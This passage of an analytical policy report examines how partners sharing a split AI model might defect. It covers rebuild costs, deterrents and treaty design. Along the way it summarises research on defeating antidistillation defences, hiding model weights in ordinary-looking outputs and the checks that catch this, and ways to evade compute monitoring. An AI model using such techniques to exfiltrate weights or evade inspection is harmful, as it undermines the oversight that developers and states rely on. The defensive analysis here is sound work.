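The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that a "student" model trained on them learns less. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, tested one such method, antidistillation sampling. It nudges the model towards words that should make the student worse while keeping the answer useful to an honest reader. In the original evaluation, the student's accuracy fell by about 40 per cent, while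 the copied model's own accuracy fell by 20 per cent.

Libon and colleagues used the same set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student and 5,231 school maths problems, but tested a slightly smarter attacker. The altered answers often contained repetition, and deleting it before training recovered much of the lost accuracy without extra queries. An attacker who could query a problem a second time after a wrong answer recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy at the defence's three mildest settings. If the attacker could also make every answer begin with "First", accuracy rose by about another 5 percentage points, and with enough queries the defence had almost no effect at any setting that left the teacher reasonably useful.

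The same defence therefore looks strong or worthless depending on what the attacker can do. Libon and colleagues ask anyone who claims a defence works to state how many queries the attacker may make, how many different questions it has, and what the interface lets it control and see. Otherwise the owner may rely on protection that does not exist. They also point out that strict quotas are a problem when a defence makes answers worse, because honest customers then have to ask again, and the number of attempts they need is roughly enough for a copier to undo the damage.

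Their tests covered one defence and small models, so other methods may do better. But the defences they reviewed had been tested only against outsiders who saw the text of each answer and, in one case, the probabilities of its words. A partner like Bob sees far more if he holds the last layers, because he calculates the probability of every possible next token himself, before any program can alter the choice. Changing the published answers can't hide those probabilities from him.

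### Checking what leaves the building

Rinberg and colleagues consider a different way to steal a model through its answers. An attacker who controls the machine that runs the model could hide the weights in ordinary-looking replies, a few bits at a time, and collect them by posing as a customer. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the attacker can choose words that encode the weights.

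Their check makes the randomness repeatable:

1. The machine has to draw its random numbers from an agreed starting value, or seed.
2. A separate, isolated machine receives the question, the reply and the seed.
3. It runs the same model over the finished reply and calculates which word the seed should have produced at each point.
4. It flags replies with too many words that an honest machine would have been unlikely to choose.

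The words do not always match, because chips round numbers slightly differently, so an attacker can still hide a little information where two words have almost the same score. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues cut the hidden information to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. An attacker who could have sent out a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days. The check also takes fairly little computation, because a machine can read a finished text three to ten times as fast as it can write one.

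The method suits a single holder better than a split model. On a split model, the checking machine would need all the weights, which would recreate the single copy that the partners wanted to avoid. The partners could instead run the check jointly, each with its own stage, but then a partner that wanted to cheat would be helping to check itself.

It also does not stop distillation, and Rinberg and colleagues do not claim that it does. Someone distilling the model wants the answers that an uncompromised machine would give, and those answers pass the check.

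## When a partner gains by leaving

A partner's decision to try any of these routes depends on what it would gain by having the model to itself. The condition at the start compared the cost of rebuilding, hT, with a single figure for that gain, G. Breaking G into parts shows which partners are likely to leave and what might stop them.

### The leaving condition

The literature does not seem to contain a model of this decision. A simple one, new here, is that a partner leaves if

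V − K − P > S

V is what the whole model is worth to the partner once nobody else can interfere with its use. K is the cost of the cheapest way to get the whole model, whether by retraining, theft, a deal with another partner or distillation, so it is never more than hT. P is the expected penalty, which is the chance that the others find out and act multiplied by what the partner then loses. S is the value of staying, which includes a share of the income, the use of the model and a claim on later versions. Even if leaving would be profitable, the partner must be able to pay K.

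Take a $1 billion training run with a hardness of 0.4, and suppose that retraining is the cheapest route, so K is $400 million. Suppose also that the model will earn its controller $3 billion after running costs. A partner that paid 52 per cent, and gets 52 per cent of the income, earns $1.56 billion by staying and $2.6 billion by leaving. It gains $1.04 billion, less any penalties. The same calculation for a partner that paid 2 per cent, and for a hardness of 0.05, gives these figures:

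| | Paid 52 per cent | Paid 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to training | $520 million | $20 million |
| Income from staying | $1,560 million | $60 million |
| Gain from leaving at hardness 0.4 | $1,040 million | $2,540 million |
| Rebuilding cost, relative to contribution | 0.8 times | 20 times |
| Gain from leaving at hardness 0.05 | $1,390 million | $2,890 million |
| Rebuilding cost, relative to contribution | 0.1 times | 2.5 times |

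The small partner has more reason to leave because it gives up so little, but it would have to raise $400 million, twenty times what it put in. The large partner would need to raise less than it has already spent. A high training cost therefore deters the weak partners more than the strong one, whose departure the others have most reason to fear.

At a hardness of 0.05, which is plausible for a partner that lacks only a few middle layers or will accept a somewhat worse model, the large partner's gain rises by only about a third. The small partner's position changes much more, because it might be able to borrow the $50 million the attack would require. Long and colleagues make the related point that the outsiders who matter are those who could afford the attack but not the original training. At a hardness of 0.4, these are parties with between $400 million and $1 billion to spend. At 0.05,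 the lower limit falls to $50 million, which includes many more companies.

The example is too simple in several ways. A small partner is unlikely to earn $3 billion alone without chips to run the model and customers for its services, although a rich backer might supply both in return for most of the profit. A partner's contribution may also not reflect its wealth if the shares were set by politics. In Forethought's proposal, the eight smaller founders would each pay a little under 2 per cent on average, but they include Japan and Germany, which could find $400 million. And for a government, V may have little to do with income. If a government believes that sole control would decide a war, no plausible rebuilding cost will stop it from leaving, and only the penalties for leaving and the benefits of staying could.

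### Chips, data, staff and time

One objection is that money is the wrong thing to count, because a partner with $400 million might still have no machines to spend it on. If the original run took D days, and the partner rebuilds the model using only the fraction f of the machines that it contributed, the rebuilding takes

hD / f

days. For a run of 100 days:

| Partner's fraction of the machines | Hardness 0.4 | Hardness 0.05 |
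|---|---|---|
| Half | 80 days | 10 days |
| One-sixth | 240 days | 30 days |
| One-fiftieth | 2,000 days | 250 days |

Renting more chips would shorten these times if enough were available. At $3 an hour, $400 million buys about 133 million hours on an H100, or 56,000 chips running for 100 days. That many chips made up about 5 per cent of the American stock in October 2025, and 70 per cent of the combined stock of the six other G7 members, according to Abecassis and colleagues' count. The objection therefore holds for the bridge powers, none of which could have rebuilt such a model quickly and quietly, but not for the United States.

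The number of chips a partner supplies also affects how much of the model it lacks. A stage's share of the computing is roughly its share of the layers, so a partner that supplies half of the chips for a run will normally hold about half of the model. The partner with the most computing power therefore has the least left to rebuild. Long and colleagues leave this case out because they assume that the run needs far more computing than any one participant could provide.

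Lack of data could be an obstacle for some partners. In a chain of three or more, only the first stage needs the training text and only the last needs the correct answers. A partner in the middle receives only activations and gradients, so the others could keep the training set from it. It would then have to assemble trillions of tokens of comparable quality before it could start. The 2018 experiments were based on a partner that had all the data, so they do not measure how much work this would add.

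Finding skilled staff is a smaller obstacle for a partner that leaves. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that few people can push the frontier forward, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But repairing a model takes less talent than inventing one, and the partner's own engineers will have spent months working on the original.

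### How fast the barrier falls

Rebuilding costs less each year because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the standard estimate that the computing needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, the $400 million barrier falls to $133 million after one year and $44 million after two. Each dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing as it did the year before, which lowers those figures to $103 million and $26 million.

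More recent estimates vary enormously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article giving its author's own view, offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) arrives at 16 or 60, depending on how the data are averaged. Its author's overall expectation for the next year is twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group that studies how governments could restrain AI, and it employs Barnett.) *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same.

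| Yearly fall in computing needed | $400 million after one year | After two years | $50 million after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*) | $250 million | $156 million | $31 million |
| Threefold (the standard estimate) | $133 million | $44 million | $17 million |
| Tenfold (Epoch AI's best guess) | $40 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| Twentyfold (MIRI's expectation) | $20 million | $1 million | $2.5 million |

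The figures differ partly because they count different things. The standard figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only basic training. MIRI's figure covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training and the gains from copying better models. It also measures how cheaply others can match an ability that somebody has already reached, rather than how fast the best models improve. A departing partner wants to catch up, so the higher figures are more relevant, if they are right.

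There are good reasons to doubt these estimates. The method draws a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and some of the lines rest on only two or three models. The yearly rates for different levels range from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. The critic withdrew this claim after the author removed both models and still got 44 and 16, but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have trained for the tests. Even so, the critic forecast that the compute needed for one level of ability would fall about thirteenfold in a year. Threefold a year is therefore probably too slow an estimate for catching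 up, at least on benchmarks.

Waiting also might not help the partner at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computing. If so, much of the measured progress came from building bigger models rather than from the passage of time, and costs would fall more slowly for a partner who only wants to repeat a run of fixed size. The evidence is thin, though. Epoch AI notes that the experiments were tiny and that the conclusion extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude.

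All these figures describe training a new model, which a partner can do without using its share. Rebuilding an old model may not get cheaper as quickly. Better data would help, but a better design would not, because the partner's old layers have the old design. If none of the progress helped with rebuilding, the rebuild would still cost $400 million after a year, while a new model of equal ability would cost $333 million at the threefold rate. The new model would become the cheaper option after about ten months, or after about five at tenfold a year. The partner's cost after one year at the threefold rate is therefore between $133 million and $333 million. Once a new model is cheaper, the partner's share gives it no advantage, and an outsider could match the model for the same money.

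### How long the barrier has to last

A falling barrier may not matter if the model goes out of date even faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led its index, which combines many benchmarks, for about a year from March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

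The barrier falls only modestly in seven weeks, from $400 million to $345 million if it shrinks threefold a year, or to $294 million if it shrinks tenfold. Retraining also takes time. At a hardness of 0.4, a partner with half of the machines would need 80 days, so it would typically finish about a month after a competitor had overtaken the model. At a hardness of 0.05, it would need only 10 days, and most of the model's lead would remain.

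A model that has lost the lead can still be valuable, so seven weeks is too short for most purposes. A better limit might be the time until anyone can download an equally good model. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. After that, a partner has little reason to break an agreement to gain general ability it can get for free. A barrier that lasts several months may therefore be enough for an ordinary commercial model.

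This does not hold for a model with unusual training data, such as classified material, because no open model would replace it. It also does not hold for Forethought's project, which aims at a monopoly. If the project succeeds, no competitor will overtake its model, so the partners will depend on the barrier for much longer. The draft treaty is an interim arrangement that could run for up to five years after AGI arrives. With threefold progress each year, a cost of $400 million would fall to about $1.6 million over those five years.

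A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models have appeared. Partners who divide a model to keep such an ability under control need a barrier that lasts until another defence exists, and retraining costs cannot provide one.

### Catching a partner in the act

The others can respond to a rebuild only if they notice it. Some of Barnett's findings on a related problem, how governments could enforce limits on AI training, are encouraging. A fairly small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, and very few factories make new ones. A training run that needs 56,000 chips for 100 days would be hard to hide from inspectors who knew where the chips were.

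Barnett also lists ways to evade monitoring. Smuggled chips leave no purchase records. Governments may stockpile chips before an agreement begins, or keep them in military sites closed to a rival's inspectors. A developer can also spread the training over many clusters, each small enough to escape the rules. Inspectors could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for traffic that suggests such training, but a capable state might evade both measures.

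Partners in a divided model are also hard to monitor, because each has a good reason to own a large cluster. Inspectors would have to establish what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Ideally, they could distinguish training from running a model without exposing everything else, but states may not trust such methods. Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let the rivals check that they are off, which would also stop the joint model.

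At a hardness of 0.05, a partner with half of the machines could rebuild the model in 100 days using only a tenth of them, and might explain their absence as maintenance. At 0.4, rebuilding would take more than two years, and the model would probably not be worth having by then.

Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations for unapproved training would not cover even the larger rebuild. At $3 an hour and typical efficiency, a $1 billion run uses about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and rebuilding at a hardness of 0.4 takes 2 × 10²⁶, a fifth of the limit. The project can change the limit as training becomes more efficient, but a limit designed for new models is not suited to catching repairs. The partners would need a much lower limit for any training that starts from existing weights.

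The inspectors also have to monitor ever smaller clusters over time, because training the same model takes fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later. The inspectors must catch the partner during the rebuild, because a finished model can run on a few chips, and Barnett thinks it may be impossible to prove to other states that every copy is gone.

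### What the partner stands to lose

A partner that rebuilds the model secretly does not have to leave. It can go on drawing its income from the joint project and use the private copy for its own purposes. If U is what the private copy is worth, q is the chance of discovery and L is any further penalty, the partner copies if

U − K > q(S + L)

Suppose the copy is worth $1 billion and L is zero. The 52 per cent partner risks income of $1.56 billion, so at a hardness of 0.4, a 38 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. At a hardness of 0.05, the chance must be 61 per cent. The 2 per cent partner risks only $60 million, so even certain discovery would not deter it. Deterring small partners requires some other penalty, such as a deposit they forfeit if caught.

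Losing access to later versions is probably the strongest deterrent in ordinary conditions. If models stay at the top for seven weeks, a partner that leaves with the current one soon has an old model and no successor. It would have to finance the next one alone, because it has shown possible new partners that it cannot be trusted. This deterrent disappears when a partner believes it already has the last version it will need. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could make rapid progress without any more large training runs. A partner that held such a model could build the successors itself, so the others would lose this deterrent when they most need one.

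States can also use sanctions. Under Forethought's plan, only members in good standing may buy the best chips, and countries that break the rules lose all AI-related trade. The plan also lists threats that might persuade the United States to join, which would work equally well if the United States tried to leave. The chip-making countries could withhold equipment or supply China instead, and other countries could close their markets or forbid their citizens to work on American projects.

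The treaty's voting rules undermine this, however. Enforcement is a major decision, which requires a two-thirds majority. The other members could never reach that without the United States, so it could block any penalty against itself. A simple remedy would be to suspend the vote of a member accused of a breach. Otherwise the other members would have to act outside the treaty, each deciding for itself whether to risk a quarrel with its main ally.

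### What a veto costs

Every partner in a strict split can stop the model, and some will be tempted to demand money for keeping it running. Suppose Bob refuses to run his layers unless Alice gives him a larger share of the income. He can demand at most the $400 million cost of rebuilding plus the income she would lose during the rebuild. The difficulty of rebuilding protects Bob against Alice leaving, but it also lets him overcharge her. At 0.05 he can demand much less, but she can also leave much more easily.

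Having more partners reduces this conflict, because each share is then cheaper for the rest to replace. With six partners holding equal stages, a partner in the middle could probably get a ransom of at most $20 million or $30 million from the other five. The holder of the first stage could ask for more, since that stage seems the hardest to replace. The partners should decide in advance whether the agreement allows such a replacement. If it does, a partner's veto only delays the others, but otherwise a small partner can hold up a project worth billions.

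A veto over tests and repairs is more worrying than one over money. A safety test needs forward passes through every stage, so a partner could block a test if it expected the results to count against a use it favoured. A repair, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, needs backward passes too. If the reluctant partner will pass gradients through its layers, the others can update their own layers without changing its weights, which may be enough. If it won't, they can't train the model as a whole.

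If one partner blocks a test or repair, any of the others can refuse to run the model until it has taken place, so a deadlock leaves the model switched off. That is usually the safer outcome for a model that might be dangerous, but it would be a bad one if a hospital or an electricity grid relied on the model. The partner blocking the repair could then count on the others' reluctance to cause a failure. The agreement could reduce these disputes by requiring a fixed set of tests before the model can run each month.

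### Letting some partners act for all

A rule that lets any t of n partners run the model prevents a single partner from blocking it, but requires more than one partner to hold each part of the model. If any six of nine founders must be able to run it, every layer must remain available when any three are absent, so at least four founders must hold each layer. The simplest layout divides the model into nine stages and gives each founder four consecutive ones. Any six founders can then run the model, but so can certain groups of three, because the four stages each of them holds can together cover all nine.

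Enforcing the rule exactly takes many more stages. For every group of five founders, there must be a stage that none of them holds. Two different groups can't lack the same stage, because together they have at least six members, and any six should be able to run the model. There are 126 ways to choose five founders from nine, so the model needs at least 126 stages. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, so each layer could be a separate stage, with four founders holding a copy of it.

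The groups just below the threshold then lack very little:

| Founders acting together | Missing with nine separate shares | Missing under a six-of-nine rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | 89 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Two | 78 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Three | 67 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Four | 56 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Five | 44 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

Five founders together lack only one layer. Language models still work well after losing one middle layer, so those five could probably run the model at once and repair it cheaply. Four founders lack five layers, and even three lack only fifteen, many of them next to layers they do have. A rule that requires six founders on paper might therefore require only three or four in practice. A threshold key doesn't have this weakness, because five shares reveal nothing about the key. Duplicating the layers also means that a thief can find each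 one in four places.

Partners could instead keep the split strict and store backups under a threshold key for emergencies. If each partner divided its key among the others, six of the eight, for example, could recover the layers of a partner that refused to cooperate. Ordinary use would still need everyone, and nobody could open a backup without at least six partners knowing. But a partner planning to make trouble could deposit the wrong weights, and the others would find out only when they opened the backup. They could reduce this risk by opening a few backups at random in a secure enclave and comparing their outputs on test inputs with those of the partner's live stage.

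### Exit, winding up and seizure

Some partners will want to leave in good faith, because their government has changed or they have run out of money. Forethought's draft treaty does not provide for withdrawal. An agreement would need to specify who takes over the departing partner's layers and what they pay. Unless a new partner takes them over, one of the remaining partners will hold two stages and have less to rebuild if it later leaves too. The departing partner may also keep a copy of its layers that nobody can find. The others can make that copy less useful by training the model further or, as Long and colleagues propose, by scrambling the joins between stages.

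Winding up the whole project is harder, because the partners have to decide who gets the model. They can't reliably delete it, for the same reason they can't verify anyone else's deletion. Selling it to one partner would give that partner the sole control the split was meant to prevent. For a commercial model, they could agree from the start that everyone will get a full copy on a fixed date, perhaps a year after training. This would also reduce the temptation to leave early, because sole control would last only until then. If open models really are just four months behind, the partners would lose little by sharing a model that old. They could not do this with a model whose abilities remain dangerous.

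If a government seizes a host's machines, it gets that host's layers and the chips to retrain the rest, and the other partners lose the service until they can restore those layers from a backup. The host can limit the damage by keeping its weights encrypted on disk and having the key sent from abroad each time the machines start. Cutting the power then makes the layers unreadable, although a government that seized the machines while they were running might still extract them.

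When the government is a partner, the choice of site matters more than any of these precautions. Forethought's plan puts half of the computing in the United States, but it need not put half of the layers there. If final training runs used as small a share of the project's computing as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the project could use most of its American machines for experiments and keep most of the finished model's layers elsewhere.
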